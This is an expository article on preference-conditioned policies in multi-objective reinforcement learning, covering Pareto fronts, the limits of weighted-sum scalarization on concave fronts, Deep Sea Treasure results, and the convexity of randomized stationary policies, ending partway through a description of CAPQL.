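# Preference-conditioned policies in multi-objective reinforcement learning

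## Several objectives, one policy, and a trade-off chosen after training

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each state. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward has a separate component for each of several objectives. A preference-conditioned policy takes an extra input specifying how much each objective matters, so the user can choose the trade-off between them after training.

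Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single number as its reward, but most practical tasks have several objectives. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, wants short trips, low fuel consumption and safety. To add these into one reward, the designer must decide how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth before seeing how the car drives as a result. If it drives badly, the designer changes that exchange rate and trains the car again.

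Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this loop "a semi-blind manual process". The designer sees only the policies produced by the few reward functions they tried, and may settle for an acceptable one without finding a much better one. It is also hard to predict how changing the reward values will change the results. Doubling the reward for a power station's output, for example, may not double the output. Hayes and colleagues give the practical example of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. An early study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A later study compared several ways of combining them, and some of its policies were better than the original ones.

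Even a well-chosen rate can go out of date. If fuel becomes more expensive, a faster trip may no longer be worth the extra fuel, and a car trained on the old rate needs retraining.

### Reward vectors and Pareto dominance

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions; $T$ gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another; $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states; and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. All of this is standard. The difference lies in $\mathbf{R}$, which returns a vector of $d \geq 2$ numbers at each step, one per objective. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector at step $t$, the discounted sum of these vectors over an episode is the return vector $\mathbf{G}$, and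 its expectation under a policy $\pi$ is the policy's value vector $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$:

$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots, \qquad \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{G}]$$

With a single objective, any two policies can be compared by a single number, but with several objectives each policy has a vector of values, and vectors are only partially ordered, so some pairs of policies can't be ranked. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of the policies that no other available policy dominates.

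Suppose four policies for a delivery robot have the following values for speed and energy saved, where higher is better on both:

| Policy | Value vector (speed, energy saved) | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| B | (5, 6) | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| C | (4, 5) | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| D | (6, 3) | 5.4 | 4.5 |

B dominates C, so nobody who values both speed and saving energy has a reason to choose C. A is faster than B but uses more energy, so neither dominates the other, and D is between them. The Pareto front consists of A, B and D.

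Choosing among those three takes a preference, usually stated as a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, whose entries are non-negative, sum to one, and set how much each objective counts. Linear scalarization reduces a value vector to a single number, the weighted sum $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, as in the last two columns of the table. A has the highest sum when speed's weight is above 4/7, and B has the highest when it is below 4/7.

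A convex coverage set (CCS) is a set of value vectors that contains a best choice for every weight vector. Where two policies tie, it needs to keep only one of them. Here the CCS is A and B. D is Pareto-optimal but is left out because no weighting makes it better than both A and B. It beats B only when speed's weight is above 3/4, and A only when that weight is below 1/3. Geometrically, D lies below the line segment joining A and B, and every method that chooses policies by maximizing a weighted sum misses such points. A user whose preferences really are linear, such as a trader who buys and sells goods at market prices, loses nothing by the omission.

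### Deep Sea Treasure

The field's standard small test problem is Deep Sea Treasure, which Vamplew and colleagues introduced around 2010. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) set out its rules in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a 10 by 11 grid and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Each step gives a time reward of −1. The treasure reward is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when the reward equals the treasure's value and the episode ends. In the original version, the episode also ends after 1,000 steps. Moves are deterministic.

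Deeper treasures are worth more and take longer to reach, so each treasure stands for one trade-off. Without discounting, a treasure worth $v$ at a distance of $k$ steps gives the return vector $(v, -k)$. With weight $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time, a farther treasure worth $v'$ at distance $k'$ has the higher weighted sum exactly when

$$\frac{v' - v}{k' - k} > \frac{1 - w}{w}$$

The left side is the extra treasure per extra step, and the right side is the amount of treasure that offsets one extra step for the user. That amount is one unit at equal weights and four at $w = 0.2$. Cassimon and colleagues also prove that bumping into a wall or running out of time always gives a dominated result, so only the direct routes need to be considered.

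The treasure values vary from paper to paper, so two methods that both succeed at "Deep Sea Treasure" may have solved rather different problems. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on non-linear preferences, lists among the problem's main attractions that the shape of the Pareto front is easy to change. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses a version whose front has ten points and is concave, which is the hard case for weighted sums. Other researchers chose values that make the front convex. In the software library MO-Gymnasium, the default map has a convex front and a concave one is available as an option, according to the library's page *Deep-Sea-Treasure*.

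It is also tiny, with only 60 cells that the submarine can reach, so a table of about 240 entries, one for each combination of cell and action, is enough to solve it. Success shows that a method can recover known trade-offs, but gives little indication of how well it would work in a large environment.

### One policy for every weighting

If the user's preference is known before training and will not change, one policy trained for that weighting is enough. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) calls this the a priori setting and contrasts it with the a posteriori setting, in which the user chooses after seeing the available trade-offs.

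One way to prepare for a later choice is to train and store a separate policy for each of many weight vectors, then look up the best one once the preference is known. Each policy is specialized for its weights, and if the list is short, a user can inspect the policies' value vectors directly. The drawback is the number of training runs. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three, and 286 for four. Many of those runs may produce the same policy, but the designer does not know in advance which. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) add in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* that the set of policies worth storing can also grow large as the problem grows.

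A preference-conditioned policy replaces the stored set with a single function, $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the network, the goal of training is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \cdot,\, \mathbf{w})}\right]$$

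Training seeks the highest expected weighted return, averaged over weight vectors $\mathbf{w}$ drawn from a distribution $p$. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The training program draws a new $\mathbf{w}$ for each episode and gives it to the policy along with the state. The agent acts and collects reward vectors, and the update uses the same $\mathbf{w}$ to combine the estimated values into the single number it tries to increase. After training, the user can supply any $\mathbf{w}$ and even change it during an episode.

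If the policy ignores $\mathbf{w}$, its value vector is the same for every draw, and the average reduces to $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}] \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. When $p$ is uniform over all weight vectors, $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}]$ gives every objective the same weight. A policy that ignores $\mathbf{w}$ can then do no better than an ordinary policy trained on equal weights, and any improvement on that score has to come from using $\mathbf{w}$.

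Sharing one network can avoid learning the same behaviour twice, because the best policies for two similar preferences often have much in common. However, a real network uses the same parameters for every weighting $\mathbf{w}$, so it can raise its average performance by doing well on common weightings and poorly on rare ones. A perfect learner would match the specialist at every $\mathbf{w}$, since in principle the policy's behaviour at one weighting does not constrain its behaviour at another.

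### Where the idea came from

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose preferences change over time. Their method stores a finite number of policies. When the agent receives a new weight vector, it starts from the stored policy with the highest value under those weights and continues learning. They reasoned that a small number of optimal policies may cover the infinitely many weight vectors well. Their experiments on a network-routing problem and a version of Buridan's ass, in which an animal must choose between two piles of food, supported this.

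*Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration* (Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, 2011) made the weights an input to the value function. It extended fitted Q-iteration, which estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, by repeated regression on a fixed batch of recorded transitions. The extended version makes several copies of each transition, attaches a random weight vector to each copy, computes the weighted reward, and fits a function $Q(s, \mathbf{w}, a)$ to the enlarged batch. This requires no new experience, because the reward for any weighting can be computed from the recorded reward vector.

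*Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems* (2012), by the same authors, tested the method on a simulated water reservoir that balanced flooding against irrigation. It measured the loss relative to a near-optimal solution across 11 weightings. With 10,000 recorded transitions, separate runs of the ordinary method had a loss of 0.208. The conditioned version had a loss of 0.348 with one copy of each transition and 0.190 with five. From this, the paper concluded that a single conditioned run takes less computation than separate runs once the designer wants more than about five weightings.

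Castelletti and colleagues got a more mixed result with their model of the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, where producing hydropower competes with protecting Hanoi from floods. On years outside the training data, the conditioned policy did better than the specialist when hydropower had a weight of 0.1 (−0.053 against −0.071) but worse when it had a weight of 0.9 (0.233 against 0.284). They attribute the weakness to hydropower's long planning horizon, about 200 days compared with 10 for floods, which requires more rounds of regression and lets errors build up.

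*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) applies deep neural networks to Natarajan and Tadepalli's problem of changing preferences. The network takes an image and a weight vector, and outputs a vector of expected returns for each action. The agent then picks the action whose expected returns have the highest weighted sum. Yang and colleagues built on this design a year later with a different learning rule.

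### Scoring a set of solutions

Experiments in this field usually run the trained policy under many weight vectors, collect the value vectors into a set $F$, and give the whole set a score. Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point $\mathbf{z}$:

$$\mathrm{HV}(F; \mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \{\mathbf{x} : \mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{x} \leq \mathbf{v}\}\right)$$

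Expected utility is the average, over sampled weight vectors, of the best weighted sum available in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in F} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\right]$$

Both formulas score the set as a whole, regardless of which weight vector produced each member, so they do not measure whether the policy follows the preference it receives.

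In the delivery robot example, adding policy D changes one score but not the other. With the reference point at (0, 0) and all weight vectors equally likely, policies A and B together have a hypervolume of 36 and an expected utility of about 6.14. Adding D raises the hypervolume to 37, because D dominates a small region that A and B do not. The expected utility stays the same, since D is not the best choice under any weighting.

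## Why a weighted sum cannot reach concave parts of the Pareto front

In the delivery robot example, policy D was Pareto-optimal but never had the highest weighted sum. A simpler example shows why. Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in a given state) with value vectors A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). None dominates another. With weight $w$ on the first objective and $1-w$ on the second, A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores

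$$4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

at every weight. A scores at least 5 whenever $w$ is 0.5 or more, and C scores at least 5 whenever $w$ is 0.5 or less. The better of the two is therefore never below 5, and B always loses by at least one point.

If B moves to (6, 6), its score rises to 6 at every weight. A beats it only when $w$ is above 0.6, and C only when $w$ is below 0.4, so B wins in between. The threshold is (5, 5), halfway along the straight line from A to C. A policy there would tie with A and C at $w = 0.5$ and lose at every other weight.

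With B at (4, 4), a preference-conditioned policy that maximizes the weighted sum can produce only two behaviours. As the user raises $w$ from 0 to 1, the agent follows C up to 0.5 and A from there on. The return jumps from (0, 10) to (10, 0) between $w = 0.49$ and $w = 0.51$, then stays the same as $w$ rises to 0.99. A user who wants balance, and so judges a policy by its worse objective, would value B at 4 and the other two at 0, but no weight produces B.

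### The last point that a moving line touches

For a fixed weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, the value vectors that share the same weighted sum $c$ form a straight line when there are two objectives, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane (the flat equivalent in higher dimensions) when there are more. Raising $c$ slides the line outwards without turning it. The best policy is the one whose value vector the line touches last. At that moment, every attainable vector lies either on the line or behind it:

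$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v} \leq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^{*} \quad \text{for every attainable } \mathbf{v}$$

A line or plane in this position is a supporting hyperplane of the attainable set. Yang and colleagues illustrate the same idea with projections, where the best vector has the largest projection onto $\mathbf{w}$. As a straight line moves in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$, it can't last touch the set at a point inside a dent, because at least one point beside the dent lies farther in that direction.

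The proof needs the convex hull of the attainable set, which consists of all the weighted averages of its members. Take a Pareto-optimal vector $\mathbf{p}$, and suppose that some average $\mathbf{m}$ of attainable vectors is better than $\mathbf{p}$ in every objective:

$$\mathbf{m} = \sum_i \lambda_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad m_j > p_j \text{ for every objective } j$$

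The entries of $\mathbf{w}$ are non-negative and sum to one, so $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{m} > \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{p}$. Since $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{m}$ is an average of the scores $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$, and an average can't exceed its largest member, at least one of the $\mathbf{v}_i$ scores higher than $\mathbf{p}$, though which one may depend on $\mathbf{w}$. In the three-policy example, $\mathbf{m}$ is (5, 5), an average of A and C. For the delivery robot, the midpoint of A and B is (6.5, 4), which is better than D's (6, 3) on both objectives.

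Every point strictly inside the hull meets this condition, since all its coordinates can increase slightly while the point stays in the hull. If A, B and C are the only policies, however, B is a corner of the triangle they form, and supporting lines pass through it. The rest of the triangle lies above and to the right of those lines, so B has the lowest weighted sum in the triangle, and only negative weights would make it the highest. Adding a policy that does nothing and earns (0, 0) puts B strictly inside the hull.

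Conversely, if no average beats $\mathbf{p}$ in every objective, the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a non-negative weight vector for which $\mathbf{p}$ is at least tied for best. Apart from ties, the concave parts of the front are therefore the only parts a weighted sum cannot reach.

*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) described the result as well known among engineers and gave a geometrical argument for it. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) brought it to reinforcement learning and provided three test problems with known fronts.

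### Why more training does not help

The proof holds however the agent learns. At $w = 0.5$, a conditioned network that follows B scores 4 on the training objective and one that follows A or C scores 5, so moving from B to either of them improves the objective. Longer training and a larger network bring the policy closer to the maximum, which is not at B. A finer grid of weights does not help either, because B scores below the better of A and C at every value of $w$.

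*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) shows this on a small synthetic problem with two functions to minimize and a concave front. In 100 runs, linear scalarization found only solutions at the extremes. The paper's own method found a well-spread set of trade-offs on the same problem, which shows that intermediate solutions exist.

Conditioning a policy on the preference does not let it reach concave regions if training still uses a weighted sum. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes several conditioned actor-critic designs and lists their use of a weighted sum (linear scalarization) as a limitation, because it prevents them from recovering these regions. *gTLO* makes the same criticism of earlier conditioned methods. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many recent methods are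 still based on a weighted sum, including some that their designers present as population-based search or constrained optimization.

Researchers accept the limit because a weighted sum is so convenient. The weighted sum of a return vector equals the discounted sum of the weighted rewards:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t = \sum_t \gamma^t \, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)$$

A program can therefore weight the reward at each step and pass the result to any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Most other scoring rules can't be applied one step at a time like this. Suppose the rule is to take the smaller of the two objectives, and an agent receives rewards of (4, 0) and then (0, 4) without discounting. Each reward scores 0, but the total, (4, 4), scores 4. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) gives this as the reason non-linear rules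 are difficult to use in reinforcement learning. The Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state, requires scores to add up across steps.

To reach B, the designer has to change either the attainable set or the scoring rule. Kim and de Weck (2005) changed the set. Their adaptive weighted sum method for engineering design adjusts the weights as it runs and adds inequality constraints that steer the search into unexplored regions. The constraints let it find solutions in concave parts of the front. If both objectives must reach at least 3, for example, A and C are excluded, and B scores highest at every weight. Letting the agent choose between A and C by a coin toss before each episode instead enlarges the set, adding an average of (5, 5), which dominates B.

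In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, changing the scoring rule to a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarization gave the most robust hypervolume on highly concave fronts. Chebyshev scalarization scores a solution by its distance from an ideal point. Because that point is not known in advance in reinforcement learning, the benchmark used a moving estimate.

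### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced solutions

A convex front has no concave parts, so every point on it is optimal for some weight vector. Das and Dennis point out that even on a convex front, evenly spaced weights usually fail to give evenly spaced solutions, which they trace to the relation between the weight and the slope of the front.

Suppose the front is a smooth curve $y = f(x)$, with both objectives to be maximized. The weighted sum is $wx + (1-w)f(x)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

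$$f'(x) = -\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The weight therefore selects the point where the front has a particular slope. Where the front is nearly straight, its slope barely changes, so a small change in weight moves the solution a long way. Many different weights lead to almost the same solution where the front bends sharply.

Take the curve $y = 1 - x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its slope is $-2x$, so the best point is at

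$$x = \frac{w}{2(1-w)}$$

until $w$ reaches 2/3, where $x$ is 1. Any larger weight gives the same endpoint. Eleven evenly spaced weights produce these solutions:

| Weight $w$ on $x$ | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 11 runs yield eight different solutions, four of which cluster at the top-left end of the curve, where $y$ is at least 0.95. The gap between the solutions for weights 0.6 and 0.7 is about nine times as long as the gap between those for weights 0 and 0.1. To get solutions at $x$ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the designer would need weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, but cannot know these weights before seeing the curve.

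The units of the objectives also affect which solutions the weights give. Rescaling the second objective so that its values are ten times larger leaves the available trade-offs the same, but ten of the 11 weights now give solutions with $x$ at 0.45 or below. The remaining weight, $w = 1$, gives the endpoint at $x = 1$.

If $w$ were drawn uniformly while training a preference-conditioned policy on the original scale, a third of the episodes would go to the single endpoint at $x = 1$, and less than 7% would go to the stretch from $x = 0.75$ to just short of that endpoint. Unlike concavity, this problem can be solved with a finer grid or a better choice of weights, because each missing solution is optimal for some weight.

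### Counting the treasures found

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested three learning methods on the concave version of Deep Sea Treasure. Two were forms of multi-objective Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns, one per objective, for each action in each state. One chose the action with the largest weighted sum of these estimates. The other used Chebyshev scalarization, which multiplies each objective's distance from the ideal point by its weight and picks the action whose largest weighted distance is smallest. The third, Pareto Q-learning, learns many undominated trade-offs in a single run without weights.

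Shah and Jeewa trained the two weighted methods separately at each of 11 settings, spaced 0.1 apart. Each run lasted 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.9. They repeated everything with ten random seeds and measured how many points of the front each method had found by the end.

| Method | Points found, of 10 | Hypervolume | Distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
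| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The linear method found only the nearest treasure, worth 1, and the farthest, worth 124. The map and the discount factor are enough to predict this. The farthest treasure is 19 steps away, so after discounting it is worth $124 \times 0.9^{18} \approx 18.6$, with a step penalty of about 8.6. The nearest is worth 1, with a penalty of 1. Their weighted sums are equal when the weight on treasure is about 0.30, and every other treasure lies below the line that joins them. The four settings from 0 to 0.3 should therefore lead to the nearest treasure, and the seven from 0.4 to 1 to the farthest. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) had introduced Chebyshev Q-learning on the same task with the same discount factor, and its linear runs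 split the same way, with seven settings leading to one solution and four to the other.

Hypervolume barely shows the failure. With just two points, the linear method gets 97% of the full hypervolume, because the reference point assumes a time penalty of 50 and even the slowest route has a penalty below 9. The last column shows the gap much more clearly. It gives the average distance from each point on the true front to the nearest solution found.

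Chebyshev scalarization can reach concave points in principle, but it added only one treasure, usually the one worth 3. The grid of weights explains part of this, because even a perfect learner would have found only five different treasures across the 11 settings. That is the number the Chebyshev rule selects when applied exactly to the discounted values of the known routes, with the ideal point 4 above the best value in each objective, as in the experiment.

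The remaining difference, between five and three, must come from the learning itself. Shah and Jeewa report that both weighted methods found some solutions during training and later lost them. They suggest that scalarization favours certain regions of the front, and they rule out overtraining because performance fluctuated before it settled. But successful training should make the linear method lose the intermediate treasures, since those treasures never have the highest weighted sum.

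For the Chebyshev method, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) give a more specific explanation in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Under a non-linear rule, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected as well as its current state, but a standard table contains only estimates of future rewards. Ten steps into a dive, the submarine would therefore compare the remaining routes with the ideal point as if it had just set off. This is harmless with a weighted sum, because the steps already taken lower every option's score by the same amount, but under the Chebyshev rule those steps can change which option is best. Shah and Jeewa did not test this explanation, but it fits the method they used.

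Pareto Q-learning missed only the treasure worth 24, and the benchmark seems to be at fault. That treasure is 13 steps away, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth about 6.78, with a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure worth 16 is only nine steps away, so it is worth about 6.89, with a penalty of 6.13. The smaller treasure is therefore better on both objectives, and the treasure worth 24 is not on the discounted front. The other nine points, all of which Pareto Q-learning found, give a hypervolume of 801.84, the same as the score listed for the true front.

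Van Moffaert and colleagues also had trouble reaching the treasure worth 24. Their Chebyshev method found eight of the ten treasures but reached this one in only 0.001% of cases, which they attributed to the coarse weight steps. Smaller steps would probably not have helped, because their agent also learned from returns discounted at 0.9.

Their count of eight treasures may not be comparable with Shah and Jeewa's count of three. Van Moffaert and colleagues found that a single run with fixed weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure produced six different solutions, whereas Shah and Jeewa counted only the policy that each setting had reached at evaluation. Van Moffaert and colleagues present this variety as an advantage because the result depends less on the exact weights. It is useful for collecting a set of solutions to choose from later, but it is a drawback in a preference-conditioned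 policy, where the user sets a weight to get a particular trade-off.

Chebyshev scalarization did worse than the weighted sum in Shah and Jeewa's other test, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of object and the true front is unknown. With 64 weight settings each, the weighted sum ended with 12 distinct solutions and a hypervolume of 71.38, while Chebyshev ended with nine solutions and a hypervolume of 49. A method that can reach concave points therefore does not necessarily find more of the front. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning on Four-Room because its tables do not scale to that many state-action pairs.

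## What changes when the policy may randomize

A fair coin toss between A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) before each episode averages (5, 5), which beats B = (4, 4). If the coin picks A with probability $p$ instead, the value vector becomes

$$p\,(10, 0) + (1-p)\,(0, 10) = (10p,\; 10(1-p))$$

The agent can therefore reach every point on the straight line from A to C. B was Pareto-optimal only among the deterministic policies.

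The same happens on the concave map of Deep Sea Treasure. Without discounting, the nearest treasure gives a return of (1, −1) and the farthest gives (124, −19). A policy that chooses between them with equal probability averages (62.5, −10). This is better on both objectives than going to the treasure worth 24, which takes 13 steps to reach. However, no single episode yields a treasure of 62.5, which matters to some users.

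### Why the attainable set is convex

An agent that chooses between policies by coin toss has to remember the result until the episode ends. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can achieve the same average values without this memory if the problem has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. They showed that stationary policies, which set the probability of each action from the current state alone, can reach every average of one another's value vectors. Earlier proofs had allowed the agent to mix whole policies or to change its policy over time. Lu and colleagues note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set attainable by stationary policies was irregular in shape.

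One way to prove the result uses occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s, a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Each visit earns the reward of that state and action, so the value vector is a weighted sum of reward vectors:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s, a)\, \mathbf{R}(s, a)$$

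One example is a machine with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. "Run" earns (1, 0) and keeps the machine in the same state. "Stop" earns (0, 10) and "compromise" earns (4, 4), and both end the episode. Running forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on the first objective, so the three stationary deterministic policies have the value vectors A, B and C.

Always running has an occupancy of 10 on "run", and always stopping has an occupancy of 1 on "stop". The average of the two is 5 on "run" and 0.5 on "stop", which gives a value vector of (5, 5). It remains to show that some stationary policy produces these frequencies. Every occupancy measure satisfies a flow constraint for each state $s'$:

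$$\sum_a \rho(s', a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \rho(s, a)$$

The left side is the discounted time that the agent spends in $s'$. The right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals from other steps. The averaged frequencies for the machine satisfy it, because 5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5. In general, the constraints are linear, so an average of two solutions is another solution. Any non-negative solution also gives a policy, since dividing by the total for each state turns frequencies into probabilities:

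$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s, a)}{\sum_b \rho(s, b)}$$

For the machine, the resulting policy stops with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step and runs otherwise. It needs no memory and has the value vector (5, 5). If the machine tossed a fair coin at every step instead, it would usually stop too soon, and its value vector would be about (0.9, 9.1).

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same argument to describe the whole attainable set. The flow constraints define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, whose corners are the occupancy measures of stationary deterministic policies. Value is linear in occupancy, so the attainable value vectors also form a polytope, the convex hull of the deterministic policies' value vectors. B is still a corner of this polytope, but it lies on the side facing the origin, away from the Pareto front.

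The front of expected values therefore has no concave part. By the hyperplane argument, every Pareto-optimal value vector now maximizes the weighted sum, possibly tied with others, for some weight vector.

### Limits of the convexity result

The proof uses one set of frequencies for all the objectives, so the objectives must share the same transition probabilities and discount factor. Grand-Clément gives an example where the transitions differ. Its two objectives measure performance under two models of the environment, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the first model, action 1 is worth 1, while action 2 earns nothing and lets the agent choose again. Under the second, action 2 is worth 4, while action 1 earns nothing and lets the agent choose again. Taking action 1 and then action 2 scores 1 under the first model and 2 under the second. A stationary policy can score 1 under the first model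 only by always taking action 1, which scores 0 under the second. An ordinary MOMDP avoids this problem because it has a single transition function, but the problem can arise when a designer wants one policy to do well in several simulators.

The result also assumes that every stationary policy is available, whereas a neural network of limited size can represent only some of them. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice. Two lefts earn (10, 0), two rights earn (0, 10), and one of each earns nothing. An unrestricted policy can choose the first direction at random and then repeat it, for a value vector of (5, 5). A network that cannot tell the second choice from the first has to use the same probability $q$ of going left both times, which gives

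$$\left(10q^2,\; 10(1-q)^2\right)$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is only (2.5, 2.5). The network's attainable set is a curve that bends towards the origin, and maximizing a weighted sum again finds only its two endpoints. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between two versions of the network would restore the straight line.

### A weight cannot select a point on a flat face

Randomizing makes (5, 5) attainable, but a user still can't request it with a weight. At $w = 0.5$, every point on the line from A to C has a weighted sum of 5, so the training objective does not distinguish between these points and the user may get any of them. At any other weight, the best point is still A or C.

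Lu and colleagues argue that this is the real weakness of methods based on weighted sums. Their main example has two states with two actions each. From the first state, the four deterministic policies have the value vectors (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None dominates another, but a 40/60 mixture of the second and the fourth gives (10.1, 4.4), which dominates the third. The best choice for each weight on the first objective is then as follows:

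| Weight $w$ | Best value vector |
|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | (4, 8.5) |
| Exactly 1/6 | Any point between (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | (6.5, 8) |
| Exactly 1/2 | Any point between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) |
| Above 1/2 | (12.5, 2) |

Nearly all of this front consists of randomized policies, but a weight drawn at random will almost never select one. The jumps also make training harder because, near a tie, a small error in the estimated values changes which policy looks best. When Lu and colleagues trained the weight-conditioned Q-network of Abels and colleagues on this problem, its estimates fluctuated around the corners. Between two of the corners, the estimates changed smoothly where the true optimum jumps.

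With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners gives the rest of the front, but with three or more it is less obvious which corners belong to the same face. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for just one state. Their algorithm solves the problem for one weight vector to find a first corner, then moves from corner to corner by changing one action at a time, so it doesn't need to sample weights. In a problem with five states and five actions, only 20 of the 3,125 deterministic policies differ from a given policy in exactly one state. The algorithm recovers the exact front, but it requires a small problem with known transition probabilities.

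Changing the scoring rule can also separate the tied points. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, recommend Chebyshev scalarization for this reason. For the line from A to C, the ideal point is (10, 10). A point $(x, 10-x)$ on the line falls short of it by $10-x$ on the first objective and by $x$ on the second. The larger weighted distance is smallest when the two are equal:

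$$w(10 - x) = (1-w)\,x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 10w$$

A weight of 0.5 now selects (5, 5), and a weight of 0.3 selects (3, 7). But this requires a non-linear rule, which does not fit the usual step-by-step Bellman equation.

A user who already has a conditioned policy can also mix by hand, setting $w = 0.4$ in half the episodes and $w = 0.6$ in the other half. The average return is (5, 5). But the trade-off then depends on the share of episodes given to each weight, and the user has to know the return at each corner to choose that share.

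### CAPQL: making the best policy unique

Lu and colleagues keep the weighted sum and add a bonus for randomness. Their method, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), adds the same bonus to every component of the reward vector. Since the weights sum to one, the weighted reward grows by exactly that bonus, and the policy for $\mathbf{w}$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, \mathbf{w})\big)\Big)\right]$$

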